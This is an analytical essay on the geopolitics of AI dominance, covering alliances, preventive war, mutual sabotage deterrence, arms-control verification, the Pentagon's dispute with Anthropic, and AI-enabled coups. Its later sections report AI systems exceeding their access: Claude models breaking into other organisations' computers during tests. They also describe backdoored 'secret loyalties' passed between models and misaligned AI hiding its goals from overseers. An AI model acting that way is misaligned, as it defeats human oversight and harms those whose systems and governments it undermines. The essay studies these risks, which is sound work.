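Athenian democracy did not prevent any of this. Citizens voted for the expeditions, and many earned wages rowing in the fleet. Layne cites the politician Alcibiades, who urged Athenians to keep expanding the empire because others might rule them if they stopped ruling. They voted in 415 BC to invade Sicily and lost most of the expedition. Many subject cities then revolted, and Persia paid for a fleet for Sparta, Athens' main enemy. Athens surrendered in 404 BC. The League had lasted 74 years, so an alliance can survive for a long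 time after its leader begins to exploit it.

### The American bargain after 1945

The United States had about half of world GDP in 1945, according to *The US–Chinese power shift and the end of the Pax Americana* (Layne 2018). It could have demanded tribute from Western Europe, but instead it gave about $13 billion in Marshall Plan aid, promised to defend its allies and let them sell goods in its large home market. The allies provided bases and troops, and generally accepted American leadership. The arrangement suited both sides because both feared the Soviet Union.

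Civil nuclear technology became part of a similar exchange. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share it with other countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they could have nuclear technology for electricity and medicine, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. American protection also made it safer for countries such as West Germany and Japan to go without nuclear weapons.

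Washington also used threats. In the mid-1970s it warned South Korea that the alliance was at stake, which made Seoul cancel its purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium. The controls sometimes failed. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them within about a decade.

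This American-led system limited the spread of nuclear weapons without making every member a subject of the United States. Charles Ferguson goes too far in crediting it with keeping nuclear powers from fighting one another directly, since India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and again in May 2025.

In 1966 President de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's military command and told American troops to leave France, which they did. France stayed in the alliance, kept its own nuclear weapons and suffered nothing close to the punishment of Thasos. The United States had a strong reason for restraint, because attacking or impoverishing France would have helped the Soviet Union. It had shown less restraint in 1956, when British and French troops seized the Suez Canal and American financial pressure on Britain helped force them out.

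### Testing Amodei's coalition

The coalition of democracies that Dario Amodei proposes would resemble the American order more than the Delian League, but many of its rules are still undecided.

| | Delian League | American order after 1945 | Amodei's coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members receive | Protection from Persia | Protection, markets, civil nuclear technology | Chips, AI defences and economic benefits |
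| What members provide | Ships, later mostly money | Bases, troops and nuclear restraint | Export controls, shared defence work and safeguards against repression |
| Who controls the main resource | Athens | Mainly the United States, though allies keep their own forces | Mainly the United States, though allies make essential equipment |
| What happens to a member that leaves | Athens attacks it | France left NATO's command without punishment | Undecided |

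Membership would appeal to a country with little AI of its own. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Europe hosts only 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. It warns that European countries may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic decline. Guaranteed access to chips would ease that choice.

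Amodei promises members sovereignty but doesn't propose a court, a voting rule or a guaranteed supply that would protect them from the strongest member. A future American president could demand trade concessions for continued access to the best models. The safeguards Amodei wants inside each country would protect its citizens from their own government, but they would do little for a Dutch or Korean government in a dispute with Washington, just as Athenian democracy did little for Naxos.

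Members would have more protection if they kept something the leader needed. ASML gives the Netherlands this leverage and TSMC gives it to Taiwan, while South Korea makes much of the memory used in AI chips. These industries are like the fleets that Chios and Lesbos kept when they were allies of Athens. A country that only rented American models would be more like the cities that paid Athens money, and it could lose access within hours. Data centres on its own soil and its own copies of the models would be harder to take away. But each extra copy would also give Chinese spies another place to steal the model, so the United States would have a reasonable excuse to refuse to provide one.

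The nuclear bargain is also harder to repeat with AI. A country could receive a power reactor while inspectors watched the fuel for signs of a weapons programme. One AI model might design both medicines and weapons, and its owner could switch between them without moving any material an inspector could measure. The coalition would have to control what people did with the model, which would require much more trust or much more intrusive monitoring.

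Excluded states would react differently. Small ones might join the coalition, as Amodei hopes. Brazil, India or the Gulf states could instead bargain with both sides, using free Chinese models to get better terms from Washington. China would probably invest even more in its own chips and offer its technology to countries the coalition rejected. It could also withhold materials. In April 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earth metals, and some foreign car factories soon had to stop production because they could not get magnets.

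During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which lasted from 1949 to 1994. Soviet computing fell far behind. This suggests that a coalition can deny technology to a rival for decades without causing a great war. But the Soviet Union could still protect itself with nuclear weapons. China might react much more strongly if it believed a similar coalition's AI would eventually make Chinese nuclear weapons useless.

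### How AI could weaken balancing

The speed of AI progress is probably the greatest threat to balancing. After Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse in 1890, France and Russia took almost four years to complete an alliance. In an intelligence explosion, the leader could be far out of reach before other states signed such a treaty. China took about two decades to grow from a poor country into a serious rival of the United States, and a state trailing in AI might have far less time.

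Secrecy would lengthen the delay, because an AI model is much harder to detect than an army or a fleet. Some governments might refuse to pay for a coalition against a danger they could not confirm. Others might suspect that the country asking for help was exaggerating.

AI could also reduce the leader's need for allies' soldiers. Cortés needed tens of thousands of Indigenous warriors, and the United States needed European armies during the Cold War, so these partners could demand something in return. Ferguson expects AI-controlled weapons to replace many soldiers, and argues that AI strongly favours major powers because they can run enormous drone forces from large data centres. Such forces might also help the leader in Posen's contested zone, where local fighters have benefited from their numbers and knowledge of the ground.

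But the United States would still need allies even if it no longer needed their soldiers. Ferguson himself wants it to use drone factories in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, and values Ukraine for its battlefield data. The Pentagon planned in December 2025 to reach 300,000 drones by 2027, while Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million in 2026 alone. These figures cover very different kinds of drones, but the gap is so large that the United States would probably need its allies' industry for some time.

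### How AI could strengthen balancing

After 1991, most major powers tolerated American primacy because it did not threaten their survival and might not last. A decisive lead in AI would remove both reasons. Distance would matter less if drones and cyberattacks could reach any country, and nuclear weapons would protect a state less if AI could find them. A state that expected permanent exclusion could not plan to grow first and arm later, as Layne thought China was doing, so it would have to resist early, even if doing so hurt it badly.

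America's allies might become more cautious too. If the United States no longer needed their troops, they could reasonably wonder why it would keep treating them well. They might build their own AI models and weapons without leaving the alliance. European countries are already rearming. Military spending in Europe rose 14 percent in 2025, according to SIPRI, mainly because of Russia but also because many Europeans now doubt that the United States will defend them.

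Several states also control supplies that an AI leader cannot quickly replace. Some are home to the chip suppliers, and China refines most of the world's rare earths. Any one of these states could slow the leader's expansion without using military force. But most of the chip suppliers are in countries that rely on American protection, and the Netherlands and Japan have so far used their position mainly to help Washington restrict China.

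Cutting off a country's supply of AI chips would also take time to work. If the chips last five years and a fifth wear out each year, the country will still have 80 percent of them a year after imports stop. The cutoff would slow an economy that depended on building more data centres every year, but it might not stop an intelligence explosion that took only a few months. Suppliers would therefore have to act before the explosion began, when the leader's intentions were still unclear and the profits from selling to it were very high.

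Balancing is therefore likely to work reasonably well against a lead that grows over many years in public view. China would keep building its own AI, and America's allies would have time to bargain for better terms. If the lead grew within months, alliances and new factories would probably come too late. A government that feared this outcome might consider sabotage or an attack while it still could.

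## Sabotage and preventive war against a state pulling ahead

A rival might attack early even if the leading state meant it no harm, because nobody could hold the leader to its earlier promises once it became dominant. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can cause a preventive war, which a state starts in order to keep another from becoming stronger, even though the other is not about to attack.

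Suppose two states disagree over something they could divide, such as influence over a region. If the weaker state waits, it will end up with 10 percent. If it fights now, it can expect to win 50 percent but lose the equivalent of 20 percent in the war, leaving it with 30, so it fights. If the leader loses as much in the war, it also ends up with 30. Both would be better off if the leader took 65 percent and the weaker state took 35, but the weaker state knows that the leader could take 90 percent after pulling ahead.

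| Assumption | Rival's result if it waits | Rival's result if it fights now | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise and no nuclear risk | 10 | 30 | Fight |
| A 25 percent risk of nuclear war, which would cost a further 100 | 10 | 5 | Wait |
| A promise of 35 that the rival fully believes | 35 | 30 | Wait |
| The same promise, with a 50 percent chance that the leader keeps it | 22.5 | 30 | Fight |
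| That half-believed promise and a 10 percent risk of nuclear war | 22.5 | 20 | Wait |

With no risk of nuclear war, the rival would wait only if it thought the leader at least 80 percent likely to keep its word. A 10 percent risk lowers that threshold to 40 percent. The value of 100 for the harm from nuclear war is arbitrary, and a government that set it at 500 would wait at any risk above 4 percent, however little it trusted the leader.

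Patell and Guest explain why the United States would struggle to make such a promise believable. The penalty for breaking it would have to outweigh everything a dominant state could gain, and American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary. Leaders also change, and overwhelming power might change them further. Patell and Guest therefore look for ways to make the feared attack difficult or impossible, as well as costly. Delaney suggests one in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The United States could give its AI basic instructions not to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without this rule. China would still need a way to check that the model in use had those instructions.

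### Sabotage as deterrence

In Superintelligence Strategy, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose turning the motive for attacking into a deterrent. Each major power would threaten to disable any AI project that looked like a bid for dominance, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. A government that expected its project to be wrecked before it succeeded would not start one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

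*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) from nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM would disrupt an AI project before it was finished. The paper compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is less convincing now, because Iran still had its enriched uranium in November 2026, after months of war.

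MAIM requires red lines, and each side must be able to see what the other's laboratories are doing early enough to act. The main red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without people, rather than helping human researchers do so. A government that saw its rival approaching that point would begin with mild interference, keep talking and escalate only gradually. In return, developers would avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that a rival felt it had to strike at once.

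This last condition contradicts Leopold Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down AI laboratories. Delaney points out that a government in favour of MAIM should therefore stop short of the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals can monitor its AI projects. But weaknesses that let Chinese intelligence watch a project could also let it, or anyone else, steal the model.

### The critics and the replies

Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that no event in AI development is as unmistakable as a missile launch, so the leading state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines can deter. They point out that American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. The example is only partly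 convincing, because everyone would recognise a national blackout as a disaster, while a new training run looks much like the last one.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts there would be time to respond, because a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, worries that rivals can't see enough of each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government that has adopted sabotage as policy might act on weak evidence more readily than one that hasn't.

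Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a harder objection, which is that a state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI project, and that is also the most it can lose by ignoring the threat. If sabotage works 70 percent of the time, carrying on still gives the state a 30 percent chance of dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and that its defiance would justify "sober next steps" by its rivals. If those steps include military force, the scheme ultimately depends on a threat of war.

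China might not dare to make that threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Delaney later put numbers on the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But his second step already includes that delay, so his figures imply a 42 percent chance of it. The difference of 17 percentage points is the chance that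 sabotage causes the delay and the United States refuses to back down, which is when a great war seems most likely.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. But a rational rival that knew this would have reason to attack the state pulling ahead. Losing control of an AI able to defeat every army would also be catastrophic, and the very fast progress needed to build it would leave little time for safety work. If the AI stayed under control, the few people controlling it would have the same military advantage over their own country.

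They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. The United States might hide its project, but that is difficult when it needs enormous data centres. Or China might be close enough behind to expect to win, but then the United States would lack the long lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work. Espionage poses a similar problem, since Chinese spies would erase the lead if they succeeded, and China would have more reason to attack if they failed.

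Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race whatever the other did. They illustrate this with a payoff of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. They therefore think that even inspections that are far from perfect could be enough.

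This conclusion is sensitive to the payoffs.

| Payoff for racing alone | Payoff for being left behind | Chance of the rival's restraint needed to make holding back worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | More than 11% |
| 2 | −10 | More than 58% |
| 9 | 0 | More than 50% |
| 12 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

Katzke and Futerman assume that governments see being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case, which is closer to the second row than the first. A government confident of controlling its AI might think it faced the prisoner's dilemma in the last row.

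### Whether the forecasts depend on belief

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) makes similar assumptions and also assumes that no international agreement will stop dangerous AI. If the best AI is also the best at improving AI, the leader's advantage can only grow. The race then ends in one superpower's permanent dominance, a loss of control over AI, or a war started by a trailing power. Most other countries could do little, and even chip suppliers would have leverage only until the superpowers built their own supply chains. Some countries might make a "Vassal's Wager", allying with a superpower in the hope that it wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a war and respects their independence.

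In this model, the trailing power attacks when it can see clearly that it is losing. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the same visibility will keep the peace. Good information helps the trailing power avoid war if it can negotiate or interfere in ways that don't start one, but if war is its only option, it can use that information to decide when to attack.

Rendall and colleagues agree that a race risks war, loss of control and being overtaken. But they give several reasons why war might not happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They would worry more if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion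 that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story that it is.

In the example at the start of this section, the rival's choice depends on how likely it thinks the leader is to become dominant. Suppose the rival will keep 50 percent if the leader never does. If it thinks dominance is only 40 percent likely, it can expect 34 percent from waiting, more than the 30 percent it gets from fighting. It will attack only if it thinks dominance is more than 50 percent likely. Patell and Guest point out that a rival could doubt three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use it to destroy other governments. If these doubts were independent and equally strong, the rival would have to be more than about 79 percent sure of each claim before it attacked.

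Estimates of the danger vary accordingly. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think preventive war most likely, and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND among those who think it least likely. Burdette's group set out a framework of the pressures that could lead to such a war in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

The forecasts of war therefore depend on rivals accepting the strong claims about AI, but the danger of losing control depends on how the AI works, whatever rivals believe. If only American leaders believed that AI would give them a decisive advantage, they might race without provoking a war and still lose control of what they built.

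Beliefs can also change, and American companies may help change them. When Google DeepMind's program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. Chinese officials may also be listening when American executives talk about dominance to impress investors.

### Copenhagen, 1807

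In 1807 Britain preemptively attacked neutral Denmark to keep its fleet out of Napoleon's hands. Napoleon had just made peace with Russia, and British ministers feared that he would force Denmark to join him and hand over its navy. They demanded that the Danes surrender their ships until the war ended. When the Danes refused, a British army surrounded Copenhagen, and in early September British guns bombarded the city for three nights, killing hundreds of civilians, perhaps as many as 2,000. The British sailed away with the fleet, including about 15 large warships. Denmark then allied with France, and its gunboats attacked British merchant ships until 1814.

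The Danes may well have wanted to stay neutral, but they could not guarantee that they would withstand Napoleon. Similarly, Taiwan cannot guarantee today who will control its chip factories in ten years. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

A century later, Germans building their own fleet feared that Britain would do the same to them. Admiral Fisher did suggest to King Edward VII that the navy should "Copenhagen" the German ships, and by Fisher's account the king told him he must be mad. In early 1907 a rumour that Fisher was coming led parents in Kiel to keep their children home from school. The historian Jonathan Steinberg called this fear the "Copenhagen complex". Germany kept building despite it. Admiral Tirpitz wanted to get through what he called the danger zone, the years when the fleet was large enough to provoke Britain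 but too small to resist it.

### What Bertrand Russell meant

Bertrand Russell thought a war fought after the Soviet Union had atomic bombs would be a catastrophe. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued several times that the United States should use its monopoly to make Stalin accept international control of atomic energy, by threatening war if necessary. After he spoke at Westminster School in November 1948, newspapers reported that he wanted an atomic war.

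In the 1950s Russell denied that he had ever supported a preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted that he had and said he did not repent. He said he had expected the Soviets to give way, but agreed that nobody should threaten war without being prepared to carry out the threat. Ray Perkins argues that Russell recommended only a conditional threat, while Douglas Lackey thinks this amounted to recommending preventive war. In practice the difference may have been small, because Stalin would almost certainly not have given up his bomb programme.

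American officials had good reasons not to act on Russell's idea. In April 1950 NSC-68, a secret strategy review, concluded, as the officers' 1949 study had, that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. That September President Truman publicly rejected preventive war, and the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson for offering to destroy the Soviet atomic sites.

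### China's nuclear programme, 1963–1964

President Kennedy took the idea of stopping a Chinese bomb much more seriously. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, had instructions to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's programme or tolerate American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson found in declassified records that American planners also considered sabotage, raids by Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan, and air strikes.

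Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear sites. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to change the balance of power very little, since the United States would remain far stronger. He also argued that bombing would only delay the programme, that American intelligence might have missed some sites, and that an attack would do serious political harm. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, though they sounded out the Soviets once more. China tested its bomb on 16 October. The bomb used uranium, while American analysts had expected plutonium. An attack aimed mainly at plutonium production might therefore have missed the facilities that supplied the bomb.

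In both the Soviet and the Chinese case, the stronger state was deciding whether to stop a weaker one from catching up. It could risk waiting because it would still be able to retaliate afterwards. In the AI forecasts, the weaker state must decide whether to stop the stronger one from pulling further ahead, and it expects to lose its ability to retaliate if it waits. It therefore has a stronger motive to attack than Truman or Johnson had, but also a more dangerous opponent. Japan's position in 1941 was more similar, because its leaders attacked a much stronger United States partly out of concern that American shipyards would soon build a fleet Japan could not match.

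### Verified limits and their difficulties

Mutual limits on AI would be meant to prevent the shift in power, so that nobody would have to trust a dominant state's promises. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Inspections must show that a country is complying without revealing so much that they help its enemies. Katzke and Futerman take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is rare. Limits work best on a technology whose military uses are easy to distinguish from its civilian ones and which has not yet spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general does not meet these conditions, but they think superintelligence does, because building it would require the largest data centres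 and nobody would yet depend on it.

That was easier to argue when they wrote in 2024. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering, so a data centre that serves ordinary customers can also speed up research on the next model. Inspectors who counted the chips would still have to learn what the chips were doing, which would bring them close to company secrets and perhaps military work. The governments would also have to agree on who gives up what first, and disagreement over this was one of the obstacles to the Baruch Plan.

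Better software would gradually undermine a limit on chips. If AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a project that needs a million chips today will need about a thousand in five years and a single chip in ten years. Progress would probably slow long before that. But an agreement meant to last until 2040 would have to restrain research as well as hardware, and research is much harder to inspect. Rendall and colleagues expect that superintelligence will eventually be possible on widely available machines. They think joint work on AI safety might succeed even if limits fail, and that it would improve the chances that whoever built superintelligence first knew how to control it.

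Experts also disagree about enforcement. Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders understood the danger, the prospect of conflict might be enough to keep them to an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary governments would not sign without a way to detect and stop cheating, which they believe the threat of sabotage provides. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience, which would make an attack on American AI less effective. A rival might still be tempted to strike before that protection was complete.

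American politics may be as large an obstacle to a deal as inspection. Wildeford and Delaney warn that a president who negotiated under the threat of sabotage could appear to be giving in to blackmail. A deal would also roughly preserve the present balance of power, and some Americans would rather keep the chance to make the world more democratic. A president who signed and then cheated would have to hide the AI project from Congress and most of the government as well as from foreign inspectors, so very few people would know what it could do or who was giving it orders.

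## Who would hold the power, and whether it could become permanent

Forecasts of AI hegemony usually name a country, but the power might belong to a ruling group within it, to the company that built the AI, or to the AI systems themselves if people lost control of them. For example, if a president hid the world's most powerful AI from Congress and most of the government, a few officials and engineers would control it, rather than the United States as a whole. Foreign governments would care about this as much as the country's own citizens would, since a treaty with Washington would be worth little if someone else controlled the AI.

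### How a company came to rule India

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For a century and a half it mostly traded from fortified ports and was too weak to defy the Mughal emperor. In the 1740s it began hiring large numbers of Indian soldiers, called sepoys, to fight its French competitor. In 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 Company troops, most of them sepoys, against the ruler of Bengal, whose army was perhaps fifteen times as large. Clive won at Plassey mainly because he had made a secret deal with Bengali bankers and with enemy commanders, and the commanders held back their men.

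In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, home to some 20 million people. The Company spent much of the money on soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By 1803 it had about 200,000 troops, twice as many as the British army, according to the historian William Dalrymple in *The Anarchy* (2019).

Parliament intervened when the Company ran out of money. In 1772, after a famine in Bengal and a financial crisis in London, the directors asked the government for a loan. Ministers demanded some control over the Company in return, and later Acts extended that control.

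| Act | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1773 | The Company had to show ministers its letters on war and finance, and Parliament named its first governor-general |
| 1784 | A government board took charge of its political, military and tax policy |
| 1813 | The Company lost its monopoly of trade with India |
| 1833 | The Company gave up trading and governed India on the Crown's behalf |
| 1858 | The Crown took over its territory and army |

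This took 85 years, partly because many members of Parliament owned Company shares and letters took about six months to reach Calcutta. The Act of 1784 declared that conquest in India was against Britain's wishes and honour, but Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, went on conquering. The Crown took full control only after most of the Company's Bengal army had mutinied in 1857.

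An AI company could also use its income to acquire more power, and a government might have far less than 85 years to respond. But the Company's army was on the other side of the world and never threatened Parliament, whereas an American AI company's staff and many of its data centres are within reach of American courts and police. Its need for money also gives others some influence over it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's list that includes deals by Anthropic for $500 billion of computing power. No company can pay for that without investors and customers, and a government can discourage both from dealing with it.

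### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government tried to do this to Anthropic. The company had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, drawing on a later court opinion. In January Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept this, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon soon ordered it removed within 180 days.

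Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations. He and President Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing.

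Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Claude and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

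Each side had a reasonable worry. A general can't plan a campaign around software that its supplier might restrict halfway through. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit when the law predates the technology and the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to interpret it.

The government showed that it could exclude a company, at a cost that Anthropic puts at billions of dollars, but it didn't get Claude on the terms it wanted. It could accept that result because other companies sell comparable models. If one company had the only AI capable of winning a great war, a government would be much more likely to seize that AI than to remove it from government computers.

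### Rule without soldiers and officials

Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and AI surveillance could replace informers, so both disputed uses would be valuable to anyone who wanted to rule by force. Until now, even dictators have needed many people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Commanders of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

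An officer's refusal to obey doesn't always prevent a crackdown. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government imprisoned him and found other commanders, whose soldiers killed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people that June.

Suppose a coup needs the help of 100 officers, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing and warning others. The chance that at least one does so is then 63 percent. If AI cuts the number needed to five, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Civil servants provide a similar check, since a government that wants to rig an election or arrest its opponents needs clerks to alter the records and police to make the arrests. An elected president could misuse obedient machines in the same way as the foreign dictators Leopold Aschenbrenner fears.

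### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They identify three ways AI could help heads of government, military officers or the leaders of AI companies seize power. AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader, like an army of drones whose software obeys only the president. The systems could have a secret loyalty that someone inserted during training. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the best systems, and use millions of copies to plan strategy, hack computers and design weapons while its opponents had only older models.

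Secret loyalties are a particular concern in the paper because AI increasingly helps to build AI. If a company's chief executive secretly trained one model to serve him, that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. The military might buy those successors years later and test them without finding anything wrong. The plotters would not need to control the whole army. The paper points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

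Its proposed safeguards, in simplified form, match the three dangers.

| Danger | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | Train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and let no single person command enough military AI to carry one out |
| Secret loyalty | Have independent experts audit the training, and stop insiders from tampering with it |
| Exclusive access | Give several independent bodies the strongest systems, and make companies disclose what their models can do |

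These measures could conflict with the pursuit of a military lead. AI that refuses unlawful orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones by mistake, and Judge Katsas warned in his opinion of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Sharing the best systems among several bodies also makes them easier to steal.

Disclosure also has drawbacks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to private information when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers. That may well be true, but it leaves the public relying on METR's word. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk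 Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

For now, armed forces still need many people, and that is a better protection than any of these safeguards. American officers choose the targets in Maven, and ground crews load the aircraft. A country would lose that protection gradually as it automated those jobs, but it could decide to keep people in some of them even if machines were faster.

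### If nobody controls the AI

Anyone using AI to carry out a coup or establish hegemony would need it to do as they wish, and *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that it won't. The paper predicts that AI will go far beyond human ability, pursue goals persistently, and have goals its makers did not intend, because current training methods can't reliably specify an AI's goals. An AI with the wrong goals would have reason to hide them until people could no longer stop it. The paper predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Many researchers think this is much too confident. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has given a 10 percent chance of extinction within 20 years as a reasonable number for governments, though he has also put the risk of an existential disaster above 50 percent.

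Evidence from late 2026 suggests that oversight of the leading models is still unreliable. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on that report.

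Limited ability makes today's models safer, but this is little reassurance to a would-be hegemon, whose model would have to be capable enough to defeat a great power. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic calls severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour "very unlikely", but considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

Anthropic also took months to notice one of its own models' break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue, so the cases are weak evidence that Claude had harmful goals. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed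 some of the relevant tests. Staff found the fourth case in August, seven months after it happened, while collecting records for METR. A later search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

A small group that seized power would probably find it harder to oversee AI. It would depend on AI to control the population, so it couldn't safely switch the AI off, and it would have few trusted people to check what the AI was doing. A successful human coup could therefore be a step towards rule by AI.

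### Why dominant powers declined

If people did keep control, their hegemony would still have to avoid the problems that ended earlier hegemonies. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy emphasised overextension, in which a great power takes on more commitments than its economy can support, spends heavily on its forces and neglects the investment that made it rich. Philip II of Spain fought the Dutch, the Ottomans, the English and the French, and defaulted on his debts four times despite his silver from the Americas.

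AI would probably reduce this danger by making forces cheaper and the economy larger, but it could also tempt a government to take on many more commitments. In the war on Iran, the United States had fast AI-assisted targeting but still faced a stalemate and a naval blockade.

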